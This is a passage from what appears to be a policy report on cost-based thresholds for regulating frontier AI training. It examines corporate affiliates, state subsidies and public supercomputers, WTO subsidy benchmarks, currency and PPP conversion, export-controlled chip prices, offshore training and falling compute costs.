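Two of the cases they cite are less encouraging than the reply. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. New York's highest court held in 1966 that dividing the fleet this way was not enough to make him personally liable. In *Owens Corning*, a federal appeals court in 2005 reversed an order consolidating a bankrupt group. Their labour case fits much better, because it applied very nearly the test a cost trigger needs. The Supreme Court agreed in 1965 that several companies with one owner could count as a single employer, so that their combined receipts met the minimum for federal jurisdiction.

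Within one country, legislators can settle this in the statute instead of leaving it to judges. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text refers only to an "individual or entity", but adding "together with its affiliates" would prevent most splitting of costs between related companies. New York's 2026 law already includes affiliates when it measures revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply on domestic evasion by wholly owned companies seems right.

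A test based on voting shares works less well for minority shareholders. Amazon can own at most 12 percent of Anthropic, and its Anthropic shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, while a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The test would therefore treat Anthropic and Amazon as unrelated. That is probably right about who runs Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the two companies set the price of compute between them at arm's length.

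The reply is weakest when the affiliates are in different treaty states. Suppose a group's company in state A spends $84 million on the first 60 percent of the example run, then transfers the partly trained parameters to an affiliate in state B, which spends $56 million to finish it. Each state counts only its own company's spending and accurately reports a figure below $100 million. All the doctrines that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite come from American law, and state B's courts need not follow them. If A treats 25 percent of the votes as control and B requires a majority, A would count an affiliate with a 30 percent shareholder as part of the group, while B would treat it as a separate company.

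Obvious evasion is also harder to stop when the companies are in different states. Inspectors in A may be certain what the group is doing, but they can't demand records from the company in B, and B's government may welcome the laboratory. A treaty could include its own test for whether one company controls another, and require the parent's home state to report for the whole group. Tax authorities already use a similar system. Groups with revenue of at least €750 million file one report in the parent's country, which shares it with other tax offices.

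Adding up spending by model would avoid the question of control. Each state would report the chip-hours used on its territory to train a given set of parameters, whoever owned the companies, and the treaty would apply one notional price to the total. State B would still need to find out that its company had started from parameters trained in state A, and the people best able to provide that information work for the corporate group.

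## State subsidies and publicly owned computers

A government can lower a laboratory's computing costs, much as a parent company can for an affiliate, but no tax office will object to the price. It can subsidize the chips, the loans used to buy them, the building or the power. It can also pay part of the cost of renting computers, or own the computer and let the laboratory use it for free. How much each kind of support changes the cost of the example run depends mostly on whether it lowers the cost of the chips.

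### Support for chips, buildings, power and rent

The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to attract chip factories, and the government awarded up to $6.6 billion of it to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, for factories in Arizona. Very little of this may reach developers, since NVIDIA could keep the money. Even if a subsidy paid a quarter of the manufacturing cost that Cottier and colleagues estimate for an H100 cluster, and NVIDIA passed on every cent, the listed price would fall by only 5 percent.

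Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's legislative audit commission valued the state's exemption at $928 million in fiscal 2023. A 6 percent sales tax would add about $5 million to the cost of the example run, so an exemption matters only when the total is already close to the trigger.

Cheap finance matters more. The example run on self-owned chips at the listed price costs $107 million, including Epoch AI's capital charge and the building. About $25 million of that is the return on the money tied up in servers and network. An interest-free state loan for the whole purchase would reduce the cost of the run to $82 million, and a loan that saved the developer just a third of that return would bring it below $100 million.

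Electricity discounts get more attention but reduce costs much less. In November 2025, Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* cited a Financial Times report that bills had fallen by up to half for some of the largest Chinese data centres using domestic chips. Il Sole 24 Ore names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia as provinces that offer the discount, and reports that data centres with foreign chips don't qualify. Most domestic chips use more power for the same work, so part of the discount only offsets the extra use. Halving the power price saves $3 million on the example run and, at the energy shares Cottier and colleagues found, 1 to 3 percent of a model's development cost. According to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*, local governments also compete with cash incentives, and these could be worth far more than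 the power discount.

The table starts from the $107 million figure and applies one form of support at a time.

| Support | Saving | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $107 million |
| Half-price electricity | $3 million | $104 million |
| A quarter of the chips' manufacturing cost, fully passed on | $4 million | $103 million |
| Free land and building | $18 million | $89 million |
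| Interest-free loan for servers and network | $25 million | $82 million |
| Free servers and network | $83 million | $24 million |
| Free use of a complete public data centre | $107 million | Nothing |

Compute vouchers cover part of a customer's cost of renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of vouchers covering up to 30 percent of the rental cost, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Shenzhen covers up to 50 percent, with a budget of 500 million yuan ($68 million) a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*.

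At $2 a chip-hour, a 30 percent voucher would cut the example run from $140 million to $98 million, just below the trigger. That voucher would use up half of Shanghai's budget, and a 50 percent voucher would cost more than Shenzhen's programme spends in a year. But the cities cap what one company can get. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026) gives a limit of 40 million yuan for manufacturers renting AI compute, or about 4 percent of the example run's rent. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* describes the vouchers in several cities and provinces as help for small and medium-sized firms. So vouchers probably don't keep any frontier run below a $100 million trigger at present, though a city could raise the cap for one favoured laboratory.

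### A model trained on a public machine

Switzerland's open model Apertus shows how hard it is to price a training run when the state owns the computer. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps computer in Lugano. *Apertus* (2025), the first technical report, gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and around 6 million chip-hours for the main run of the larger model. Part of the project's funding also came as chip-hours rather than money. A release statement from Swisscom (2025) describes an investment of over 10 million chip-hours by CSCS, along with support from the board that oversees the federal universities.

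CSCS's price list, in *CSCS Business Model for Partnerships* (Fernandez, 2025), gives tariffs for a node of four GH200s, NVIDIA chips whose peak speed equals the H100's. Dividing these by four gives the per-chip tariffs in the table. The table's first row instead divides the cost of keeping Alps running by the machine's 10,752 NVIDIA chips. The centre's director estimated that cost at 15 to 20 million francs (Euronews, 2024), and the calculation assumes this is a yearly figure.

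| Price basis | Francs per chip-hour | Apertus, main run | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs only | 0.16–0.21 | CHF 1.0–1.3 million | CHF 11–15 million |
| Academic subscription | 0.71 | CHF 4.3 million | CHF 50 million |
| Academic pay-per-use, largest users | 1.02 | CHF 6.1 million | CHF 71 million |
| Industry, largest users | 2.55 | CHF 15.3 million | CHF 179 million |

At any 2025 exchange rate, the example run would cost less than $100 million at the academic subscription rate and well over $100 million at the industry rate, using the same chips in the same building. Fernandez says the centre charges more for its web-based service, the one open to companies, because that service carries a greater risk of unused capacity.

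Even the academic rate, which CSCS sets to recover its costs, excludes some of them. The fees cover hardware, staff, maintenance and electricity, but the centre provides floor space, the large cooling loops and the internet connection for free. The rate also reflects an older hardware price. PSI's *Merlin-7*, from a Swiss research institute that uses Alps, reports that supply shortages later doubled the price of NVIDIA chips. A private developer who bought at the later price would report a higher cost for the same work.

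Cash spending would be a worse measure of a model's cost. CSCS invested 63.3 million francs in 2024 and 21.7 million in 2025, the year Apertus came out, so a state that reported spending when it occurred would record much of the money before the model existed.

Chip-hours are easier to find, but the cost estimate depends on which hours are counted. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that continued training from the first models. The project had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours, and the logged production runs used about 2 million. At the academic subscription rate, the full allocation would cost 6.4 million francs and the logged runs about 1.5 million. For two weeks, training could run only on nights and weekends because an unrelated job needed the whole machine, a restriction for which a commercial customer might have demanded a refund.

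### What public machines can hold

Academic computers are still small by frontier standards. The example run would occupy all of Alps for about nine months. The H100 section of France's Jean Zay machine can supply 12.75 million chip-hours a year, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The Lucie model used 574,564 chip-hours. The example run would need the whole section for five and a half years. JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 GH200s, could finish the run in four months if no one else used it.

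JUPITER also serves the European Union's AI factories, a network of public supercomputing sites that give start-ups and small companies free computing time. The European Commission puts investment in supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. One access route offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of what the example run uses.

Interviews in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) indicate that national computing centres seek out developers of open models because large jobs test their machines. The operators of the Jean Zay supercomputer, for instance, invited the BLOOM project. A developer invited for this reason could argue that part of its free computing time was payment for testing the machine.

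Military and state laboratories may have no price list. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer, at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, cost about $600 million and has some 44,500 AMD chips with roughly the H100's peak speed. At 40 percent utilisation, it could do the example run in a little over two months. Spreading the purchase price over six years would assign $18 million to the run, but the laboratory would receive no bill, and the state would instead give up about two months of weapons simulations.

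Gulf states have mostly supported AI with money, which leaves better records. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by Abu Dhabi's government, trained its Falcon 180B model on Amazon's cloud using about 7 million A100 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million. A cost trigger would count the whole sum because Amazon charged for the computing, even though a government paid.

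Assigning a notional price to chip-hours would treat all these developers alike. *EngGPT2* (2026) values about 250,000 chip-hours at €500,000, assuming a price of €2 each. At the same price, the main Apertus run is worth €12 million. This method requires the state to report the hours honestly and the parties to agree on a market price. Of these two requirements, agreeing on a price has the most precedent in trade law.

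### How trade law measures a subsidy

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may charge extra import duties to offset another member's subsidies, so they need a way to calculate them. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy exists if a government or public body makes a financial contribution that confers a benefit. Grants and uncollected taxes count, as do loans, shares, and goods or services "other than general infrastructure". Article 14 measures what the recipient gained rather than what the state spent:

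- **Shares** confer a benefit only if the investment is inconsistent with the usual practice of private investors in that country.
- **Loans** confer the difference between what the firm pays and what it would pay on a comparable commercial loan.
- **Loan guarantees** confer the same kind of difference, with and without the guarantee, after adjusting for fees.
- **Goods and services** confer a benefit if the government charges less than "adequate remuneration", judged by market conditions in the country that provides them.

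The loan rule is easy to apply to the example run. If a state bank lends the $708 million for the cluster at 3 percent and a commercial bank would have charged 8 percent, the benefit over the run's six months is about $17 million, which a regulator could add to the developer's own interest bill. More state support would go uncounted under the rule on shares. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024. Because private investors took part in the same round, an investigator would have trouble finding any benefit.

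If the industry tariff is the Swiss market price and the Apertus project paid the academic subscription rate, the benefit is about 1.83 francs per chip-hour, or 11 million francs for the main run. If the project paid nothing, the benefit is the full 15.3 million francs.

A trade investigator subtracts the price paid from the market price to find the subsidy to be offset. A cost trigger needs only the market price, so it avoids several common disputes in trade cases, such as whether a subsidy is specific to one industry or whether a state-owned supplier is a "public body". In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled in a case brought by China that majority state ownership alone doesn't make a company a public body. Prusa and Vermulst agree with that ruling in *United States Definitive Antidumping and Countervailing Duties on Certain Products from China*. Under a cost trigger,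 a chip-hour from a state telecoms company would have the same value whether or not the company was a public body.

The trade agreement would not be enough by itself, because it covers subsidies that affect trade in goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is normally a service. The agreement does apply to chips, and it prohibits subsidies that depend on using domestic over imported goods. The Chinese power discount appears to fit that description.

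### Benchmarks from another country

A market price is a poor benchmark if the state sets it. Suppose a government owns most of the computers in its territory and rents them out at 70 cents a chip-hour. Private cloud companies there have to charge about the same to keep their customers. The example run would then cost $49 million at the average local price, and a comparison with private prices would show no subsidy.

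The WTO faced this problem in a dispute over Canadian timber. Canadian provinces own most of the country's forests and sell companies the right to cut trees. The United States considered the fees too low and compared them with prices in its own northern states. A WTO panel found that Article 14 required the use of private Canadian timber prices because such prices existed. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in *US–Softwood Lumber IV* (2004). vLex's *World Trade Organization* summarises the ruling as allowing an investigator to use another benchmark after establishing that private prices are distorted, provided the benchmark relates to prevailing conditions in the country. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the American prices related to conditions in Canada.

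Canada's other complaints resemble problems that arise in re-costing a training run. *United States Final Determination with Respect to Certain Softwood Lumber from Canada* lists an inaccurate factor for converting American log measurements into cubic metres, and a change of benchmark state between the preliminary and final decisions. Canada also wanted proof that a subsidy for logs had passed through to the companies that bought them. The Appellate Body agreed that this proof was needed for logs sold at arm's length to unrelated sawmills. The same issue of pass-through arises when a state subsidises a chip factory and a developer buys the chips.

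The dispute continued after the ruling. In May 2024, a panel under NAFTA, the old North American trade agreement, was still examining whether Nova Scotia's prices were a fair benchmark for Alberta, along with conversion factors and the cost of hauling logs (NAFTA panel, 2024). Regional prices would cause a similar problem for compute, since an hour of computing may not cost the same in Inner Mongolia as in Shanghai.

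When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted special rules on dumping and subsidies in Section 15 of its accession protocol. The rule on dumping, which means selling abroad for less than at home, let importing countries disregard Chinese home prices unless producers showed that market conditions prevailed in their industry. That default expired in December 2016. China argued that other members then had to use Chinese prices, and brought a case against the European Union, which disagreed. The panel suspended its work in 2019 at China's request and never published a ruling. The subsidy rule has no expiry date. It lets importing countries use benchmarks from outside China where there are "special difficulties", but they should first try adjusting Chinese terms if practicable.

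Governments oppose outside benchmarks partly because these raise the duties their exporters pay. Their fairer objection is that a foreign price can't easily separate a subsidy from a natural advantage. Some Canadian wood would be cheap under any policy because Canada has so many trees, and Switzerland could make the same argument about the lake water that cools its Alps supercomputer. A government may also take the use of a foreign price as an accusation that it has no real market. A cost trigger imposes no duty, but governments would still have a reason to want a lower benchmark, because it keeps more of their laboratories outside the rule.

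A treaty could therefore adopt the principle of *Softwood Lumber IV* without its procedure. The parties would agree in advance on one price per chip type and apply it to everyone, so no state would have to prove that another's market was distorted. The price would not adjust for local conditions, which seems acceptable for a rule meant to find large models rather than penalize cheap ones. If the parties wanted case-by-case benchmarks, they would need their own tribunal, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

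Under trade law, investigators may examine records in another member's territory only if that member doesn't object, and may examine company premises only if the company also agrees. If a government or company refuses to provide necessary information, Article 12.7 lets investigators decide on "the facts available". An AI treaty could adopt the same rule and let inspectors estimate the cost of an unreported training run from chip deliveries or a site's power supply. States would contest those estimates, as China contested similar American findings in a case it brought in 2012.

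The rule works less well where no price existed. Prusa and Vermulst recount that in the 1980s the US Department of Commerce decided it could neither identify nor measure subsidies in Soviet-style economies, so it imposed no duties against them. A weapons laboratory poses much the same problem, even in a market economy. Inspectors with good evidence of its power supply could estimate how many chip-hours it had used, but the dollar figure would come entirely from the treaty's price list.

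## Exchange rates, purchasing power and national price differences

A treaty that counted what developers actually spent would have to convert yuan, euros and dirhams into dollars, while one with its own price list in dollars would not. For yuan, the two standard conversion methods differ by a factor of about two. Suppose a Chinese developer completes the example run for 500 million yuan, or about 7.1 yuan per chip-hour. That is $75 million at the market exchange rate of early December 2026, but $147 million at purchasing-power parity (PPP).

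### What the two rates measure

The market exchange rate is the price at which people trade one currency for another. China's central bank set its reference rate at 6.7052 yuan to the dollar on 3 December 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*人民幣中間價站上四年多高點 與美元呈現「雙強」格局*, 2026). Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the rate at which a given basket of goods costs the same in two countries. *China Average PPP Conversion Factor 1990-2025* lists China's PPP for 2025 as 3.40 yuan to the dollar, so a basket that costs $100 in the United States would cost 340 yuan in China.

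The price level ratio, as Our World in Data calls it, is the PPP divided by the market rate. China's is about 0.51, so goods and services there cost about half as much on average as in the United States. The World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024) explains that comparisons at market rates overstate the size of rich economies because prices there are higher. A cost trigger that uses market rates has the same weakness. If two developers employ equal numbers of guards and technicians but one pays half the wage, its spending at market rates is half as large for the same work.

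The price gap between countries comes mostly from services. Traders can narrow large differences in server prices by buying where servers are cheap and selling where they are expensive, but they can't do this with a haircut or a guard's night shift in a data centre. Factories in rich countries produce a lot per worker and can pay high wages. Barbers and guards there have to earn something comparable or they would change jobs, even if they do no more work per hour than barbers and guards elsewhere. Our World in Data's *PPP conversion factor for private consumption* calls the pattern of higher prices in richer countries the Balassa–Samuelson effect.

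This suggests a mixed method that converts traded inputs at the market rate and everything else at PPP. The table applies each method to the 500 million yuan, and the mixed row assumes that traded inputs make up 80 percent of that amount.

| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | 500 million yuan in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Market rate, January 2026 | 7.0187 | $71 million |
| Market rate, 3 December 2026 | 6.7052 | $75 million |
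| 80% at the December market rate, 20% at the 2025 PPP | 6.7052 and 3.40 | $89 million |
| PPP, 2021 | 3.99 | $125 million |
| PPP, 2025 | 3.40 | $147 million |

The mixed result depends on which spending the rule counts. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware makes up about 90 percent of amortised cost plus energy, and at that share the run converts to $82 million. For full development cost, they put the hardware share at 47 to 64 percent, which would convert a budget of 500 million yuan to between $101 million and $113 million, above the trigger. However, these shares come from developers who mostly pay American or British wages. Lower Chinese wages would probably make hardware a larger share of the budget and reduce the converted total.

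### How the International Comparison Program builds a PPP

PPPs come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a statistical project in which 176 economies took part for 2021. Each collects prices for items from a common list. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* describes how statisticians turn these prices into one rate:

- **Within a category**, such as rice, they divide each item's price in one country by its price in the other and take the geometric mean of the ratios. If one server costs $30,000 or 210,000 yuan and another costs $10,000 or 60,000 yuan, the ratios are 7 and 6, and their geometric mean (the square root of 42) is about 6.5.
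- **Across categories**, they weight each result by how much the two countries spend on that category.
- **Across countries**, they average the direct comparison with indirect ones through other countries. This makes the rates consistent, so that going from yuan to yen to dollars gives the same answer as going straight from yuan to dollars.

Because of the last step, the rate between the yuan and the dollar depends partly on prices in third countries and on which countries are included in the comparison. This does little harm in a study of living standards, but if a treaty used these rates, a correction to Brazilian prices could in principle bring a Shanghai laboratory under the rules.

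The World Bank describes PPPs as approximations subject to sampling, measurement and classification errors. It also advises against using the price level ratio to rank countries strictly, and a trigger at exactly $100 million needs more precision than a ranking does. China's National Bureau of Statistics reports in *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021* that it collected prices at about 16,000 outlets for the 2021 round, but it still regards the programme as experimental.

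Some Chinese economists think the official PPP rate is wrong. Chen, Yu and Guo (2025), writing for CF40 Research, note that World Bank data put China's consumption per person at about a sixth of the American level, while their earlier work put it at roughly half. One possible explanation, which they test with prices closer to everyday transactions, is that the existing PPP rate overstates Chinese prices. If the true rate were 20 percent lower, at 2.72 yuan to the dollar, the 500 million yuan would become $184 million. A Chinese treaty negotiator would have little reason to cite this research, since a lower rate raises the dollar cost of Chinese projects and brings them closer to a trigger.

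### Which conversion fits chips, power, buildings and staff

The economy-wide PPP is poorly suited to measuring the cost of a training run. Household spending accounts for around 55 percent of GDP on average, so food, clothing and rent weigh heavily in the basket. But the ICP also runs separate surveys for machinery and equipment, construction, and government pay, and a treaty could use the parities from those surveys.

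For machinery and equipment, the World Bank asks countries to price industrial, transport and electronic goods, including import duties, delivery and installation. Statisticians deduct only the discounts that most buyers can get, so the prices don't reflect the private discounts that large cloud companies negotiate. The 2021 round also predates the H100. Its regional results still support treating hardware as a traded good, because North American prices were above the world average, and Sub-Saharan African prices well below it, for every kind of spending except machinery and equipment. A parity for machinery would therefore probably be much closer to the market rate than 3.40 is. For chips, the market rate seems good enough and is far easier to look up. The ICP also uses market rates for imports and exports, because collecting the prices would cost too much.

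Electricity needs no currency conversion if the developer reports kilowatt-hours and the treaty assigns them a price. If power makes up 9 percent of the 500 million yuan, it costs $7 million at the market rate and $13 million at PPP, so the choice of rate matters only when the total cost is near the threshold.

The case for a separate purchasing power parity is strongest for construction. The ICP put North American construction prices in 2021 at 291, with the world average at 100. The building accounts for $18 million of the example run at American prices, which would fall to about $6 million at world average prices. The actual difference would be smaller, because the $18 million includes electrical and cooling equipment, much of which manufacturers sell internationally.

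Staff costs are harder to convert. The ICP's pay survey covers public employees such as teachers and health workers, so it is a poor guide to the pay of AI researchers. Many researchers could work in either country, so the most sought-after probably earn salaries closer to American ones at market exchange rates, while the pay of technicians and office staff follows local prices. A rule that counted salaries would therefore need at least two conversion rates for the same payroll.

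### The index-number problem

Even perfect price data don't produce a single PPP, because PPP depends on whose purchases statisticians price. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented prices, that an American and a Chinese laboratory each develop a model using only chip-hours and engineers. Engineers are relatively cheap in China and chips are relatively cheap in the United States, so each laboratory uses more of the input that is relatively cheap in its country.

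| | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 60 million at $1.50 | 30 million at 12 yuan |
| Engineer-years | 100 at $300,000 | 400 at 600,000 yuan |
| Total at its own country's prices | $120 million | 600 million yuan |
| Total at the other country's prices | 780 million yuan | $165 million |

At American prices, the Chinese laboratory is the bigger spender, by $165 million to $120 million. At Chinese prices, the American laboratory is, by 780 million yuan to 600 million. Each comparison implies its own PPP. The Laspeyres index uses the American quantities, and the Paasche index uses the Chinese ones:

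**Laspeyres = Σ(Chinese price × American quantity) ÷ Σ(American price × American quantity) = 780 ÷ 120 = 6.50**

**Paasche = Σ(Chinese price × Chinese quantity) ÷ Σ(American price × Chinese quantity) = 600 ÷ 165 = 3.64**

The Chinese laboratory's 600 million yuan is $92 million at the Laspeyres rate and $165 million at the Paasche rate. Both rates are calculated correctly, but a $100 million trigger applies only at the Paasche rate. The International Comparison Program (ICP) uses the geometric mean of the two, called the Fisher index. Here it is 4.86 yuan per dollar, which converts the spending to $123 million.

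Valuing a country's output or spending at prices unlike its own makes it look larger, which economists call the Gerschenkron effect. The effect complicated estimates of Soviet military spending. The World Bank avoids methods that value every country's spending at one set of prices, because those prices resemble the ones in large, rich economies and make poorer economies look larger than they are.

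A drawback of the Fisher index is that the converted parts of a bill don't add up to the converted whole. In the example, the parity is 8 yuan to the dollar for chips and 2 for engineers. Converting the two parts of the Chinese bill separately gives $45 million and $120 million, or $165 million in total, while converting the whole bill at the Fisher rate gives $123 million. The mixed method converts each item separately, so it tends to give the higher figure. China could fairly object to this, even if it accepted every price.

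### Managed currencies and the date of conversion

Market rates avoid these problems, but central banks can influence them. China's central bank sets a midpoint for the yuan each morning, and the currency may trade up to 2 percent either side of it, according to Zawya's *China's yuan pulls back from 32-month high on weaker fix* (2026). When the yuan fell sharply in November 2026, the bank kept the next day's midpoint almost unchanged. A strategist quoted in Bloomberg's *PBOC Anchors Yuan With Stable Fix as Volatility Jumps After APEC* (2026) said the currency "continues to be policy driven to a substantial degree".

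A dollar trigger is more likely to cause disputes over whether a currency is undervalued than to lead a government to weaken its currency. No government would do that to keep one laboratory below the trigger, since the effect on trade would far outweigh any benefit. But other states already suspect China of holding the yuan down to help its exporters, and a weak yuan also makes Chinese training runs look cheaper in dollars. If a treaty partner insisted that the fair rate was 5 yuan to the dollar, the 500 million yuan would equal exactly $100 million. PPP can't settle that dispute, because the World Bank warns against using it to judge whether a currency is undervalued.

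The treaty would also have to say which of the day's exchange rates applies. On 3 December the midpoint was 6.7052 yuan to the dollar, but the yuan closed at 6.6593 in mainland trading. A run that cost 670 million yuan would have cost $99.9 million at the midpoint and $100.6 million at the closing rate.

Some countries have several official rates at once. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) converts Iran's GDP at the official rate up to 2017 and at the rate from a domestic currency-trading system after that, because IMF staff judged that the newer rate better reflected actual transactions. Treaty inspectors would need someone with the authority to make such judgements, and the state concerned would probably contest them.

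The conversion date affects the dollar figure more than the choice between the midpoint and closing rates. The midpoint moved from 7.0187 yuan per dollar in early January 2026 to 6.7052 in December, so the same bill of 685 million yuan converts to $98 million at the first rate and $102 million at the second. The IMF uses the year's average rate for flows such as trade and government spending, and the year-end rate for debts. By analogy, monthly rent would be converted at the average rate over the training run, though this works less well for chips bought years earlier.

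Suppose a Chinese developer paid $97 million for imported chips in January 2026 and recorded the cost as 681 million yuan. An inspector who converted that figure in December would get $102 million. The developer would appear to have crossed the cost threshold only because the yuan rose against the dollar. Converting each purchase at the rate on its own date avoids this, but the inspector then needs the dated invoices as well as the total.

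### Chip prices under export controls

Converting chip prices at the market exchange rate makes sense only if traders can even out prices between countries, and American export controls are meant to block that trade. The United States has restricted sales of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to China since October 2022, which has left Chinese buyers with smuggled chips, weaker versions designed to comply with the rules, and domestic chips.

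The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese traders were selling smuggled servers with eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, around 50 percent more than similar products cost in the United States. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more memory, if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Reuters reported later that month that NVIDIA planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module, compared with more than 1.75 million yuan on the grey market. Neither price is quite what an economist means by the cost of the chip, because NVIDIA's would include the payment to the US government and the grey-market price includes a smuggler's margin.

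Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, sells its Ascend 910C in a system of 384 chips called CloudMatrix. The Financial Times put the price at about $8 million in 2025, or about $21,000 per chip including networking. SemiAnalysis estimated the system's speed at 300 quadrillion operations a second, or about 780 trillion per chip. At 40 percent utilisation, the example run would take 89 million chip-hours. If Huawei's newer software limited utilisation to 25 percent, it would take 142 million.

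Rents have moved in the opposite direction from purchase prices. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that an eight-chip H100 server in China rented for 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of about 180,000, after investors had built more data centres than customers needed. The Financial Times also found low rents in China for older A100s in 2024, when small cloud companies there charged about $6 an hour for an eight-chip server, against about $10 in the United States. On A100s at those rates, the example run would cost $167 million in China, where the chips could not legally be sold, and $278 million in the United States.

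The table shows the cost of the example run at these Chinese prices, converted at the exchange rate of 3 December 2026. The purchase rows assume the hardware lasts six years and leave out electricity and buildings. The H200 rows also leave out the rest of the server, and only the Huawei row includes the network.

| Hardware in China | Reported price | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server, rented, early 2025 | 75,000 yuan a month | $134 million |
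| H100 server, rented, at the earlier peak | 180,000 yuan a month | $323 million |
| B200 server, smuggled, July 2025 | 3–3.5 million yuan | $33–38 million |
| Eight H200s, NVIDIA's planned price, December 2025 | 1.5 million yuan | $37 million |
| Eight H200s, grey market, December 2025 | 1.75 million yuan | $44 million |
| Huawei CloudMatrix, 40% utilisation | About $8 million for 384 chips | $35 million |
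| Huawei CloudMatrix, 25% utilisation | About $8 million for 384 chips | $56 million |

If a treaty counted actual spending, American export policy would help determine which Chinese laboratories it covered. A developer that pays 50 percent more for hardware gets two-thirds as many chip-hours for the same money, so export controls that raise Chinese hardware prices would bring smaller Chinese models under the rule, and China would surely object. A rule based on Chinese rental prices for computing in 2025 would have had the opposite bias, because a glut of data centres had made computing cheap.

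Smuggling also weakens the evidence of what a developer spent. A developer can't easily show an inspector an invoice for chips it wasn't allowed to buy, and its government may prefer not to ask for one. A notional price for each type of chip would let the developer report its chip-hours without revealing what it paid, though it would still have to admit to having the chips.

### Training in another country

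Chinese companies can also, in some cases, legally use restricted chips by renting them abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in Southeast Asian data centres. Earlier that year, The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with NVIDIA chips. If each server held eight chips, the example run would have taken more than three years on those servers.

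Contracts like these can involve several countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips for about $100 million, with a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, lined up as the customer. The purchase price alone is close to the trigger, but it was paid by Indosat, which wasn't training a model, and not by the start-up.

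Applying the PPP rate of the developer's home country would badly misstate the cost of a run bought abroad. Suppose a Chinese laboratory pays a Malaysian cloud company $70 million for a run. The laboratory records this as 469 million yuan, which converts to $138 million at China's PPP rate, although it bought nothing at Chinese prices. The ICP converts imports and net purchases abroad at market exchange rates, and a treaty that used PPP for domestic spending would need the same exception.

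Host-country prices are easier to defend because the developer faced them, but a developer can choose the host country. A laboratory close to the trigger would have a reason to send its data to the country with the cheapest chip-hours, even if its engineers preferred another. New York's 2025 definition avoided this by using American prices wherever the chips were. A treaty could do the same with a price not tied to one country, such as an average across several large rental markets.

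The host country would still have to report the chip-hours, because China can question the developer but can't inspect servers in Malaysia. Malaysia can count the hours its data centres sell, but it may not know what the customer trained. If both governments reported the run, it would be counted twice under the treaty unless the reports identified the same model. If Malaysia stayed outside the treaty, China could pass on only the developer's own figure.

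## Falling chip prices and a fixed sum of money

An agreed exchange rate fixes the value of a bill on one day, but a treaty may stay in force for decades, and the amount of computing that $100 million buys changes every year. That amount tends to rise over the long run. From late 2025 to October 2026 it fell, at least for anyone renting H100s, and in November some rents for newer chips dropped sharply within weeks.

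### How a fixed sum drifts

The size of run that costs exactly the threshold amount follows from three numbers:

**compute at the threshold = sum × inflation adjustment ÷ price per FLOP**

At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million rents 50 million H100 hours, or about 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the example run's 40 percent utilisation. Cottier and colleagues used a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, based on the trend in how much computing a dollar's worth of chips can do. If the price per FLOP keeps falling at that rate, about 28 percent a year, $100 million will buy about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP after five years. If the law also raises the sum by 3 percent a year for inflation, it will buy about 4.1 × 10^26.

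The 0.14 figure is rough. It is for 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the one-time gains from less precise number formats, which would make the fall faster. It also implies smooth progress, although chips improve in steps with each new release.

The table starts from $2 an hour and applies the 0.14 rate. The last two columns combine an unindexed $100 million with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

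| Years elapsed | Cost of the example run | FLOP that $100 million buys | Same, with 3% indexing | Smallest run covered if both tests must be met | Smallest run covered if either test is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 1 | $102 million | 9.8 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| 2 | $74 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
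| 3 | $53 million | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 5 | $28 million | 3.6 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

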